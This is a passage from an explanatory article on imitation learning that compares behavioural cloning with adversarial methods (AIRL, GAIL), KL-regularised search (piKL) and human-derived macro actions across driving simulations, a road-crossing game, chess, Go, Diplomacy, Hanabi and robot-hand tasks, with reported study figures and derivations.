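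The clones matched people's actions on 79.4% of the held-out highway steps, but people did nothing on 79.4% of those steps, so an agent that never touched the keyboard would have matched them just as often. Log-loss gives better evidence that the clones learned something about driving. Theirs was 0.617, a modest improvement on the score of about 0.77 for an agent that ignored the road and always used the group's average action rates. AIRL matched people on 62.9% of steps, well below what doing nothing would achieve.

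### How certain AIRL was when it was wrong

AIRL's log-loss in the crossing game was 15.67, far worse than the 1.61 from guessing uniformly among the five actions. Yet the action AIRL rated most probable matched the person's more than half the time. Both results are possible only if the agent gave almost no probability to what people did the rest of the time.

AIRL missed 45.1% of the decisions. If its correct predictions added nothing to the log-loss, each miss cost on average

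$$\frac{15.67}{0.451} \approx 34.7$$

in natural-log units, or *nats*. That corresponds to a probability of $e^{-34.7}$, about one in a quadrillion. The correct predictions must have cost something, but not much. With five actions, the favourite has a probability of at least 0.2, which costs at most 1.61. Even if every correct prediction cost that much, the misses would still average 32.8 nats.

On the highway, the same calculation gives 4.422 / 0.371, or about 11.9 nats per miss, and at least 9.2 after allowing for the loss on correct predictions. This means the agent gave people's unexpected actions a probability between one in 10,000 and one in 150,000. These figures are averages of logarithms, so a minority of extreme misses could account for much of the total, and a typical miss may be less extreme. But in at least some situations, the agents had come to assign nearly all the probability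 to one action when people took another.

The difference would be noticeable in a traffic simulation. Suppose pedestrians step back from the kerb 5% of the time in a certain situation. A clone that gives this action a probability of 3% will show it less often than it should, but an AIRL agent that gives it a probability of one in a quadrillion will almost certainly never show it in a simulation of any practical length. The clones' log-loss of 0.948 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities they gave to people's actions was about 0.39.

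### Hesitation

The AIRL agents also waited less than people. Players stood still on 39.1% of steps in the crossing game, and the agents' rate in their own rounds was 15.5 percentage points lower. Kim and colleagues sorted the training situations into ten groups by whether the player was on a road and how close the nearest car was. People stood still more often than they went forward in six of the groups, while the AIRL agents did so in only two.

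The clones' rate of standing still was, on average, 4.8 points above or below the person's, while AIRL's was 15.7 points off. The researchers had removed the pause at the start of each round from the training data, which could make any agent wait less, but the clones learned from the same edited recordings.

Lee and colleagues had already seen this pattern on the highway, where their AIRL agents acted more often than the students. They note that earlier researchers found a similar difference between people and reward-trained agents in Atari games. One suggested reason is that pressing a key takes effort and people can only react so fast. Both affect the demonstrations, so AIRL could in principle learn them. Lee and colleagues suspect that it misses the occasional times when a tired or inattentive person fails to act where they normally would.

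A clone can reproduce lapses without any information about their cause. If a tired driver fails to brake in 5% of the situations where she normally would, a clone trained on enough data will also fail to brake in 5% of them. Because the recorded state doesn't include tiredness, the clone will spread these lapses evenly over the session rather than concentrate them when she is tired. Even so, a simulated driver who sometimes fails to brake is more useful for testing an automated car than one who never does.

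### Who crossed the road

For the crossing game, Kim and colleagues also report whether each outcome difference is positive or negative. Adding the differences to the players' own rates gives the following results for the held-out maps.

| | Crossed safely | Hit by a car |
|---|---|---|
| People | 51.9% | 45.0% |
| Clones | 38.3% | 61.6% |
| AIRL agents | 78.9% | 19.9% |
| GAIL agents | 1.3% | 98.4% |

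In one of the training runs, 46 of the 52 AIRL agents had a higher success rate than the person whose demonstrations they were trained on. The clones were closer to people, but they were not faithful copies, since they were hit in 62% of rounds and the players in 45%. The clones had evidently learned most of the players' habits but not all of the care that helped the players avoid being hit.

Part of the clones' shortfall depends on how the researchers ran them. For the main results, each clone chose its actions at random according to its probabilities. Kim and colleagues also ran the same networks so that they always took the most probable action. Success rose from 38.3% to 59.4%, which is above the human rate, and collisions fell to 32.3%. But the clones became less human-like, with their action-rate deviation rising from 0.024 to 0.092, slightly worse than AIRL's and about the same as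 GAIL's. A clone that always takes its most probable action drops everything that people do only occasionally, including mistakes and sidesteps. Success rose without any further training, so a higher success rate alone does not show that a method has learned more about the task.

GAIL's near-total failure is surprising, because Fu and colleagues found a negligible difference between GAIL and AIRL when both imitated a trained program. To check whether they had tuned GAIL badly, Kim and colleagues retrained it with networks as small as AIRL's. Its action match on the rounds it had trained on was 57.0%, compared with 56.8% before. Some other tuning problem could still explain the failure, so GAIL's scores here are weak evidence about GAIL in general.

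Kim and colleagues' highway results don't show whether standard AIRL did better or worse than the students. Their foresight-limited variant did worse, crashing in about 83.5% of rounds in new traffic, compared with 72.4% of all rounds for the students. AIRL's advantage over people in the crossing game may therefore not carry over to the highway.

The clones probably did badly on the highway too. The students cleared the road in 14.6% of the held-out rounds and crashed in 72.9%, so an agent that crashed every time would differ from them by 0.146 on clearing and 0.271 on crashing. The clones' gaps were close to these values, at 0.141 and 0.257, as were GAIL's, at 0.146 and 0.270. AIRL's were smaller, at 0.123 and 0.163. AIRL was therefore closer to people than cloning was in how the drive ended, most clearly in how often the agent crashed.

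### Is the test biased towards cloning?

Kim and colleagues note that the clones do well on log-loss and action match because cloning trains directly on the probability of people's actions. A method trained for a particular measure will usually score better on it than a method trained for something else. AIRL trains agents to produce whole runs that a classifier can't tell from human ones, so it seems unfair to judge it by single decisions in situations that people reached.

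This objection is partly right, but the clones were scored on maps that were not in their training data. If resemblance means doing what a person would do in the same situation, training for that is the right approach rather than a way of gaming the test. The objection also doesn't explain why the clones' action rates were closer to people's in both games. Those rates come from rounds that the agents played by themselves, and cloning never trains on such rounds, while AIRL trains on millions of steps of them. The action rates are only moderate support for cloning, because the difference in the highway game was small (0.023 against 0.031) and an agent can have the right rates while acting at the wrong moments.

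Memorisation explains some of the clones' success on familiar maps but not their lead on new ones. In one training run, the clones matched 76.5% of decisions on the training maps and 68.8% on the held-out maps, while AIRL matched 57.0% and 54.4%. AIRL's match dropped less because it fitted the people less closely on the training maps. Its low match is therefore not mainly a failure to generalise. Giving it more maps of the same kind would probably not help much, though more data might help the clones a good deal.

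A stronger reason for caution is that every AIRL agent in the study received a task reward, which on the highway was a penalty of 50 for a collision, so the results don't show how an AIRL agent would behave without one. Kim and colleagues mention the task reward only for the versions of AIRL. If GAIL agents didn't receive it, that could help explain why they crashed so often. It would also mean that adversarial training can match human decisions poorly even without a task reward.

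Other researchers adjust AIRL's reward in similar ways. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) uses AIRL to predict how people drive and adds a constant to the learned reward to promote survival. According to the paper, the constant doesn't change which behaviour is optimal with respect to the discriminator. But an agent that receives extra reward for every moment it stays on the road has an incentive to avoid accidents that the people it imitates might have had. A clean comparison with cloning would need human demonstrations and an AIRL agent without a survival bonus.

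### What a clone leaves out

A drawback of cloning for psychologists is that it provides action probabilities but no reward that might help explain them. Lee and colleagues found that features of the rewards inferred by AIRL predicted students' scores on an impulsivity questionnaire with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.48 for simple measures such as average speed and number of crashes. The 0.72 is probably too high, because they used only reward features that already correlated with the questionnaire among the same 47 students. Jeong and Ahn found a smaller advantage with 309 players of the crossing game. In the test data, inferred rewards predicted self-reported risk-taking with a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.22 for behavioural measures.

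An inferred reward can evidently contain information about a person even when the agent trained on it copies that person poorly. Lee and colleagues' AIRL agents predicted the students' actions with a mean accuracy of 64%, compared with the 20% that Lee and colleagues give for chance, but were least reliable at predicting when a student would slow down. The inferred reward may be enough for a researcher who wants to know why someone drives recklessly, but one who needs a simulated driver that brakes when that person would has more reason to start with a behavioural clone.

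## The case that adversarial training resembles people better once the agent acts for itself

Suppose a driver drifts half a metre towards the verge while reading a road sign, then notices and steers back. A network trained by behavioural cloning can drift the same way, but people usually correct early, so the recordings contain few examples of a car that close to the verge. The network still has to output a steering angle there, and its training doesn't ensure that the angle is sensible. If the car drifts further, its situation resembles the recordings even less. The car may end up in a ditch that no demonstrator went near, even though the network matches people's steering almost perfectly in the situations they recorded.

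The main argument for adversarial training is that an agent that has practised the task can learn to get back to where people would be. This matters in a simulation because the agents' own actions lead to every situation they face.

### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how costly this *compounding error* can be. Suppose a run lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the agent makes mistakes at a rate $\epsilon$ in the states that the demonstrator visits. If $J$ is the expected cost of a whole run, then

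$$J(\text{agent}) \leq J(\text{demonstrator}) + T^2\epsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 100² × 0.001 = 10. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the extra cost would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

The factor of 100 between these figures arises because the agent never recovers from a mistake. An error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps averages 0.1 mistakes per run. In the worst case, all the mistakes happen on the first step, so 10% of runs go wrong immediately and lose all 100 steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that errors do compound this badly in some problems. They also cite a milder example, in which a program predicts a sequence from its own earlier outputs. Their formula for that example gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps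 at the same error rate.

The bound applies to resemblance as well as performance, because the researcher can choose what counts as a cost. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, the cost can be set to 1 each time the agent does something else. Under the bound, an agent that disagrees with the demonstrator once in 1,000 recorded decisions could disagree 10 times in 100 decisions when it acts by itself.

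Mistakes can do less damage when the demonstrator is able to recover from them. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake adds to the total if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If $u$ is 3 because a good driver can recover from any mistake, the limit in the example falls to 0.3. However, $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the states that the agent itself visits, and cloning does not train on those states.

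### When cloning's errors compound and when they don't

More recent theory is more favourable to cloning when the agent chooses from a short list of actions, as in the crossing game. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that a clone trained on log-loss need not get worse as runs get longer. Although longer runs offer more chances to go wrong, they also contain more decisions to learn from.

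Log-loss helps because it adds up neatly over a run. The environment responds in the same way to a person and an agent, so its part cancels, which leaves

$$\text{KL}(\text{human runs} \,\|\, \text{agent runs}) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{human}}(\cdot|s_t) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot|s_t)\right)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the clone's log-loss over a run, minus the lowest log-loss that any model could achieve. The left-hand side compares whole runs, including how they end. Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability of any outcome can differ between the clone and the person by at most $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$. If the clone's log-loss is 0.0002 above the minimum on each of 100 steps, the total is 0.02, and its success rate must be within 10 percentage points of the person's. The clone can achieve this without learning to recover from mistakes, because it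 rarely makes them.

This standard is demanding, though, because a clone can predict people almost as well as possible and still have a noticeably different success rate. A test round of the crossing game has about 45 decisions, and the clones' success rate was 13.6 points below the players'. An excess log-loss of only 0.0008 per decision is enough to allow a gap that large, and the clones' total log-loss was 0.948.

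Continuous actions, such as steering angles and motor forces, are harder to imitate because the agent can never match them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the resulting errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state and the system naturally settles down after a disturbance. In their construction, the recordings fit two possible systems, so an agent that has only the recordings can't tell which one it is in, and a correction that steadies one destabilises the other. In a simulation they designed to be difficult, taking no action eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

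Their result covers any method that learns from recordings alone and produces a smooth policy with at most a fixed amount of random noise, including inverse reinforcement learning if the agent never practises. AIRL's advantage in such cases would therefore come from its simulator, as inferring a reward would not be enough by itself.

Robotics researchers have also found ways to limit the problem without a simulator. Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. They also found that errors grew less with *diffusion policies*, which can represent complicated distributions of actions, and even less with *action chunking*, where the agent commits to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) likewise recommends chunking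 and more varied demonstrations, on the grounds that changing the learning procedure alone can't prevent errors from growing exponentially.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) describes a case where errors can grow as $2^H$ over $H$ steps, or about a thousandfold over ten steps. It shows that predicting the demonstrator's actions from earlier states reduces this growth. A policy that acts on delayed information reduces it as much as one that uses action chunks, so the benefit doesn't require committing to several actions.

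### Learning to recover by practising

The most direct remedy is to ask the demonstrator for help. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the agent acts, the demonstrator says what they would have done in each state it reached, and the agent retrains on the enlarged dataset. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method for reducing compounding errors. DAgger teaches the agent how this particular demonstrator would recover, but the demonstrator must be available during training, which isn't possible when the data are recordings of strangers at a junction.

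AIRL and GAIL use the discriminator instead. AIRL's reward depends partly on where the agent is, as in the earlier crosswalk example. An agent that drives near the verge 20 times as often as people do gets a reward of ln(1/20) ≈ −3.0 for each step there, even if it acts as they would, so it learns to steer back to the middle of the lane. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* describes a clone that gets into trouble as having "run off the rails", and argues that inverse reinforcement learning can train an agent to recover.

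But if no recorded driver ever came near the verge, the discriminator has no example of how a person steers back. It rewards the agent for returning to familiar states, whether by a gentle correction or a sudden swerve. The recovery may therefore look human only if the demonstrations include recoveries.

### Predicting traffic

The driving study *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* gives the clearest evidence for this view. It simulates the vehicles around an automated car to predict how they would respond to the car's plans. The policy that controls these vehicles was trained on recordings of 36,279 vehicles at 11 locations, including roundabouts, junctions without traffic lights and merging lanes. Each simulated driver observes the road and other vehicles within 30 metres. Every 0.2 seconds, its network outputs a mean and a spread for the next acceleration and steering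 angle.

The researchers trained one version by cloning and another with AIRL. They then started simulations from recorded situations with 2,080 test vehicles, let the learned policy drive every vehicle for 10 seconds, and compared the results with what the real drivers did. These are averages over seven training runs:

| Method | Position error after 10 s | Collided | Left the track |
|---|---|---|---|
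| Cloning | 14.35 m | 10.61% | 5.88% |
| AIRL | 13.63 m | 0.65% | 0.23% |

Real drivers hardly ever crash in any given 10 seconds, so avoiding collisions here makes an agent more like them. This is the reverse of the crossing game, where the human players collided in almost half their rounds. The clones' collisions are also what compounding error would produce. Since clones drove all the vehicles, one clone's mistake could put its neighbours in unfamiliar situations too.

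The gain in predicting position was much smaller, at about 5%, but it was roughly twice the standard deviation between training runs, so it is probably not due to chance. AIRL mainly stopped the simulated drivers from doing things people almost never do. It also had the smaller outcome gap in Kim and colleagues' highway game, 0.123 against 0.141.

Two changes to AIRL complicate the result. In the original version, the reward is negative on average whenever the discriminator can usually tell the agent from people. In this study, the simulated drivers responded by immediately leaving the track, which ended the run and the negative rewards. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank, 2023) describes this as a general problem with adversarial rewards. Agents are encouraged to prolong a run when rewards are positive and to end it early when they are negative,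 and in some environments even a constant reward can do better than a learned one.

This is why the driving study added a survival bonus of 5 per step. The total reward then stays positive unless the discriminator gives a probability below 0.7% that the driver is human. With the study's discount of 0.95, the bonus adds up to about 92 over a 50-step training run, and a car that crashes early loses most of it. The clone received no bonus, and the study doesn't separate the bonus's effect from the effect of practice.

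The other change was to add random noise to the human actions when training the discriminator, with the same spread as the agent's own noise. An agent needs to vary its actions during reinforcement learning to discover what works, but this makes its driving jittery and easy to detect. With noise in both sets of actions, the discriminator has to rely on differences other than jitter. The agent therefore no longer loses reward for being jerkier than a person, which matters if the goal is motion that looks human.

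The AIRL drivers cut corners as people do, and their accelerations and steering angles largely overlapped with the recorded ones. But in the one example the researchers examined closely, the simulated car waited at a stop line for less time than the real one. The researchers suggest this may be because people take time to start moving after deciding to go, and because some drivers stop for longer than others. The AIRL agents in the crossing game also moved too soon, so practice doesn't reliably teach an agent to hesitate like a person.

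### What human judges thought

DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* tested a combination of cloning and adversarial training in 2020. In a virtual playroom, one person gave an instruction, such as to lift an object next to a table, and another carried it out. The researchers recorded 610,608 of these episodes, which lasted 55 seconds on average. Their agents took 15 actions per second, so an agent that made a mistake on one action in 1,000 would make at least one mistake in about 56% of episodes of average length.

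The researchers used cloning to teach the agents which action to take, then added a GAIL-style reward whose discriminator received short sequences of images and language, but not the agents' actions. Cloning therefore trained the agents to do what people do in a given situation, while the adversarial reward encouraged them to reach the situations people reach. The discriminator could have distinguished people from agents by memorising irrelevant details, such as the exact colour of a patch of pixels in one recording. To discourage this, the researchers randomly altered the images and trained the network to recognise whether an instruction matched a scene.

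People judged the agents by watching videos or interacting with them directly. The researchers concluded that interactive training and the additional learning tasks improved behaviour beyond what cloning alone achieved. This supports adding an adversarial reward to cloning, but not replacing cloning with one. People can also judge that an agent responds well to an instruction without mistaking it for a person.

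An older experiment asked players about human-likeness more directly. In *Learning Policies for First Person Shooter Games Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Tastan and Sukthankar trained a bot for the shooting game Unreal Tournament. They suspected that bots seem artificial because they value situations differently from people, who may chase an opponent for the thrill of it even when badly injured. They recorded an expert player in combat for 45 minutes and inferred rewards for 12 combinations of health and distance from the enemy. The bot used those rewards to choose whether to shoot, move, do both or stand still.

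Thirteen participants played against this bot and a standard bot that had learned nothing from people. The researchers told them that one opponent was human. These are the numbers who rated each bot as more human-like than bot-like:

| Judgement | Standard bot | Learned bot | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking, during play | 5 of 13 | 11 of 13 | 0.02 |
| Movement, during play | 5 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.05 |
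| Overall, during play | 5 of 13 | 11 of 13 | 0.02 |
| Overall, watching a film | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 | 0.344 |

The difference during play is encouraging for such a small group, although the movement result is borderline (p = 0.055, calculated from the vote counts). When participants watched recordings of the bots, they could slow the footage down and spot repeated patterns and glitches, and the learned bot no longer had a clear advantage.

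The experiment is weak evidence on whether inverse reinforcement learning is better than cloning, because neither opponent was trained by cloning. The method also inferred the rewards by linear programming, not adversarial training, and the bot computed its policy from them before the game. Tastan and Sukthankar set the bot's aim by a simpler form of copying. They measured how far the expert's shots strayed at different distances and had the bot miss by similar amounts, which may explain some of the votes for its attacking.

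### Did early tests handicap cloning?

Some of cloning's poor reputation comes from the way researchers prepared the demonstrations. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank point out that the original GAIL experiments used only a sample of the steps in each recorded run. If a run has 1,000 steps and the researcher keeps every twentieth one, a clone has 50 examples to learn from, while an adversarial agent can compensate by practising in the simulator. Thinning the data this way makes little practical sense, because most of the effort goes into collecting the run, which already includes the other 950 examples.

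Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank repeated the comparison with complete runs on four simulated bodies, giving each method the same number of attempts to find good settings. The adversarial agents practised for a million steps. They are labelled GAIL, although the search could also select AIRL's reward. Higher scores are better.

| Body | Cloning, 5 runs | GAIL, 5 runs | Cloning, 25 runs | GAIL, 25 runs |
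|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 588 | 5,439 | 4,698 | 5,558 |
| Half-cheetah | 52 | 11,239 | 5,551 | 11,392 |
| Hopper | 701 | 3,518 | 3,272 | 3,468 |
| Walker | 909 | 5,110 | 4,956 | 5,056 |

With 25 complete runs, cloning reached 98% of GAIL's score on the walker and 94% on the hopper, but only 49% on the half-cheetah. With five runs, it never got above 20%. So thinning the demonstrations exaggerated cloning's weakness, but cloning also does badly when there are few complete ones. The demonstrators were programs and the researchers measured only scores, so these results are about performance, not resemblance to people. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank also warn that the best settings for imitating programs are not always the best for imitating people.

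A shortage of recordings is a less convincing explanation for the cloned drivers' collisions, because the traffic study had recordings of tens of thousands of vehicles. But those clones drew each action separately from a simple bell curve, which is close to the kind of policy Simchowitz and colleagues found most vulnerable to compounding error. A clone that used action chunking or a diffusion policy might have crashed much less even without practice, but the study did not test one.

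## The case for seeking reward within limits set by human data

In tasks such as winning at chess or hammering a nail into a board, the goal is already known, so nobody needs inverse reinforcement learning to infer it. Behavioural cloning does not use the goal, which is one reason clones often perform worse than the people they copy. Some researchers therefore give the agent the task reward and separately limit how far its behaviour can stray from people's.

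### Charging the agent for unlikely choices

The penalty method begins with a behavioural clone, whose probabilities serve as an estimate of $\pi_{\text{human}}$. The agent then chooses its own probabilities to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \lambda\,\text{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{human}}(\cdot|s)\right)$$

The first term is the average long-run value of the agent's choices. The second is the reverse divergence from the clone, which penalises the agent most for favouring actions that people rarely take. The number $\lambda$ is the weight on this penalty, so at $\lambda = 2$, one nat of divergence offsets 2 points of reward.

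To find the best probabilities, imagine making one action slightly more likely and another slightly less likely. At the optimum no such shift helps, so the marginal benefit must be the same constant $c$ for every action:

$$Q(s,a) - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{human}}(a|s)} - \lambda = c$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi(a|s) \propto \pi_{\text{human}}(a|s)\,\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

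The agent therefore takes people's probabilities and scales each one up or down according to the action's value.

Suppose people choose A 60% of the time and B 40%, and A has a value of 0 and B a value of 1. At $\lambda = 1$, the weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 2.72 = 1.09 for B, so the agent chooses B 1.09 / 1.69 = 64% of the time.

| $\lambda$ | Agent chooses A | Agent chooses B | Divergence from people (nats) |
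|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 42% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 36% | 64% | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 0.92 |

A large $\lambda$ gives an agent close to the clone, and a small one gives an agent that nearly always takes the better action. At intermediate values, the agent keeps the human mistakes that lose little reward and drops those that lose a lot. At $\lambda = 1$, a mistake that loses 0.1 in reward keeps about 90% of its weight, while one that loses 5 keeps less than 1%.

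If the clone gave every action the same probability, the formula would describe a soft-optimal agent, which is what AIRL assumes people are. The penalty method adds people's habits to that model.

### Chess, Go and Diplomacy

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to board games in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. For chess and Go, they used Monte Carlo tree search, an existing technique in which a program tries out sequences of moves before choosing one. It tries moves more often if they have led to good positions or if a neural network rates them as likely. Earlier researchers had shown that this approximately maximises value minus a penalty for diverging from the network's predictions. If the network is a clone of human players, the penalty keeps the search close to human play, and one setting controls how strongly.

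For chess, Jacob and colleagues used three published clones called Maia, each trained on roughly 10 million online games by players in one rating band. For Go, they trained a clone on about 73,000 professional games. The search ran 50 simulations per move. The table gives action match for the clone alone, for the best of five search settings, and for the setting with the weakest pull towards the clone.

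| Players to predict | Clone alone | Best search setting | Weakest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The prediction gains are small, but the standard error is only about 0.1 points, so all except the first are probably real. Log-loss also improved after the researchers changed how they converted the search results into probabilities. Performance rose much more, with some settings winning over 90% of games against the clone alone while also predicting people better.

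Trying to win makes a program play more like a human, probably because strong players look ahead and the clone doesn't. The clone of 1900-rated players plays hundreds of rating points below them, and search restores some of the calculation it lacks. The gain in action match grows with the players' rating, which fits this explanation.

Seeking reward can therefore bring a clone closer to people when the clone performs worse than they do. In Kim and colleagues' crossing game, a small reward for crossing safely might have narrowed the gap between the clones' success rate and the players'. But Jacob and colleagues note that the weakest Maia models appear to outplay the people they imitate when the models mostly choose their most probable moves, because training averages out individual players' blunders. Adding search to such a model would make its results less like those players' results.

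Diplomacy is harder to search. Seven players give orders to their armies and fleets at the same time, so the value of an order depends on what the other six do. Jacob and colleagues developed piKL-hedge (usually shortened to piKL) for this game. It simulates the turn repeatedly. In each repetition, every player draws an action from its current policy, and the algorithm updates its estimate of what each alternative would have earned. With more repetitions, each player's policy approaches the formula above, with $Q$ replaced by the action's average value so far.

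With $\lambda = 0.1$, piKL predicted people's orders about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six copies of the clone. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it predicted their orders less well than the clone, but about 6% better than searches with no penalty, and it scored about 5% higher than those searches. Two agents trained by reinforcement learning without a penalty matched only 29.1% and 37.8% of people's orders.

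Jacob and colleagues also proved that the divergence from the clone ends up no larger than $D/\lambda$, where $D$ is an upper bound on the reward. If scores run from 0 to 1, $\lambda = 10$ guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 nats. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the bound is 10 nats, which is too loose to be useful, so the theorem doesn't explain the close match to people found experimentally in Diplomacy.

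*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied the method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on a limited supply of hints. A partner that gives hints in a private code is little help to a person, however good the code is. The researchers first simulated human players of different skill by drawing $\lambda$ from a range of values. They trained a new policy on these players' games and used it to generate further games. Throughout, they measured the penalty against the original clone so that the simulated players wouldn't drift from human conventions. They then used reinforcement learning to train a partner for these players, again with a penalty for departing from the clone.

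It is less clear whether people like playing with such a partner. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play Hanabi with various AI partners, but left out a piKL agent because its developers had not made the model public. They found that the team's score only weakly predicted which partners people preferred.

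### A vocabulary of human movements

Researchers can make unusual actions unavailable to the agent instead of penalising them. Guo and colleagues did this for the simulated robot hand with a method called macro action quantization (MAQ). A *macro action* is a short sequence of actions that the agent carries out as a unit. MAQ builds a small set of macro actions from human demonstrations, and the agent chooses from that set.

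For the best version, the steps are as follows:

1. A window slides along each demonstration and cuts out every run of nine consecutive actions, together with the state in which it began.
2. One network, the encoder, compresses each of these segments into a list of numbers. The algorithm replaces that list with the nearest of 16 stored lists, called the *codebook*.
3. A second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the nine actions from the codebook entry and the starting state. Training adjusts the networks and the codebook until the reconstructions are close to what the person did.
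4. The agent then learns the task by ordinary reinforcement learning, except that it picks one of the 16 entries. The decoder turns this entry into nine actions, and the hand performs all of them before the agent chooses again.

The decoder also receives the state, so the same entry can produce one movement when the hand is near the door handle and a different one when it is further away.

The four tasks were opening a door, hammering in a nail, turning a pen to a target angle, and moving a ball to a target position. Each had 25 successful human demonstrations, 22 for training and three for testing. The comparison below uses RLPD, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that mixes the recorded experience with the agent's own. The agent that opened the door with the back of its hand was trained with RLPD, so access to human data was not enough to make its movements humanlike. HiMAQ is the hierarchical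 version that Luqman and colleagues developed. Similarity is scaled so that a human scores 1 and a random agent 0, and all figures are averages over the four tasks.

| Agent | Success | Time-warped states | Time-warped actions | Wasserstein, states | Wasserstein, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| RLPD | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| MAQ with RLPD | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
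| HiMAQ with RLPD | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

MAQ scored well above both cloning and RLPD on every measure of similarity to humans. These scores depend on only three held-out demonstrations per task, but the difference is large and also appeared when Guo and colleagues combined MAQ with two other learning algorithms.

Macro actions only one step long produced most of the gain in similarity, raising the time-warped similarity of states from 0.10 for RLPD alone to 0.46. Extending them to nine steps raised it to 0.56. Longer sequences mattered more for performance, as average success rose from 0.25 at one step to 0.52 at nine.

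HiMAQ adds a second, finer codebook. It maps the encoder's output to the nearest of 64 fine entries, then maps that entry to the nearest of 16 coarse ones, which the decoder turns into movement. The agent picks from the 64, but its choice still reaches the decoder as one of 16, so it has no more possible movements in any given state than under MAQ. When Luqman and colleagues had the agent pick directly from the same 16 coarse entries, average success fell from 0.61 to 0.51. This suggests that picking from the finer codebook helps the agent learn, although they trained each version only three times, so the difference may be partly chance.

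The success rates for each task show where the limit costs something:

| Task | RLPD | MAQ with RLPD | HiMAQ with RLPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Hammer | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Pen | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Ball | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

HiMAQ did at least as well as unrestricted RLPD on every task except hammering, so hammering accounts for its whole deficit in average success. People took 451 steps on average to drive in the nail, but the simulator stopped agents after 200. Unrestricted RLPD finished within this limit by driving the nail in with a single violent blow. When Guo and colleagues allowed 450 steps, MAQ's success rose from 0.56 to 0.72, so the time limit explains part of the apparent loss of skill. With the extra time, MAQ's paths moved somewhat further from the human ones. Their raw time-warping distance for states rose from 579 to 648, which was still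 below RLPD's 846.

### What the evaluators saw

MAQ with RLPD won 39% of its pairs in Guo and colleagues' test with 19 evaluators. Each agent appeared in 76 pairs, so MAQ with RLPD fooled evaluators about 30 times, compared with 18 for RLPD alone. With so few evaluators, this is fair but not overwhelming evidence that its movements look more human. Cloning had higher measured similarity than RLPD alone but fooled evaluators no more often, possibly because its frequent failures gave it away.

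The researchers then showed evaluators pairs in which both videos could come from agents. Humans won 74% of their comparisons, MAQ with RLPD 71%, cloning 43% and RLPD 38%. A win rate also depends on the opponents, so the first two figures do not show that MAQ with RLPD was almost indistinguishable from people. In a similar ranking by Luqman and colleagues, 22 evaluators compared only humans and the agents limited to human movements. Humans won 71%, HiMAQ with RLPD 54% and MAQ with RLPD 48%.

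In the second study's direct test against humans, HiMAQ scored 43% and MAQ 37%. Each evaluator saw 24 pairs covering ten agents, or about 53 pairs per agent across all evaluators, so the difference is roughly three pairs. Luqman and colleagues acknowledge that their study needs more evaluators and formal significance tests. The higher similarity scores are better evidence for HiMAQ than these votes.

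Evaluators' comments suggest what they took as signs of a human. With the hammer, they liked a lighter first blow followed by a harder one, and they noticed when an agent took aim again between blows. But they sometimes mistook human demonstrations for artificial ones. One evaluator did so because the hand overshot the target and corrected itself twice, which Luqman and colleagues blame on the remote-control equipment used to record the demonstration.

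### Adding a discriminator to a skilled agent

Researchers can also use an adversarial reward as the limit. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) first trained agents to play Super Mario Bros. by reinforcement learning, without human data. All agents earned reward for progress and for finishing a level. A "killer" earned extra for defeating enemies, a "collector" earned extra for coins and power-ups, and a "runner" earned nothing extra. After training on 50,000 generated levels, the runner finished 64.8% of 1,000 new levels at least once in ten attempts, the killer 68.0% and the collector 85.5%.

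The researchers then continued training with a second reward:

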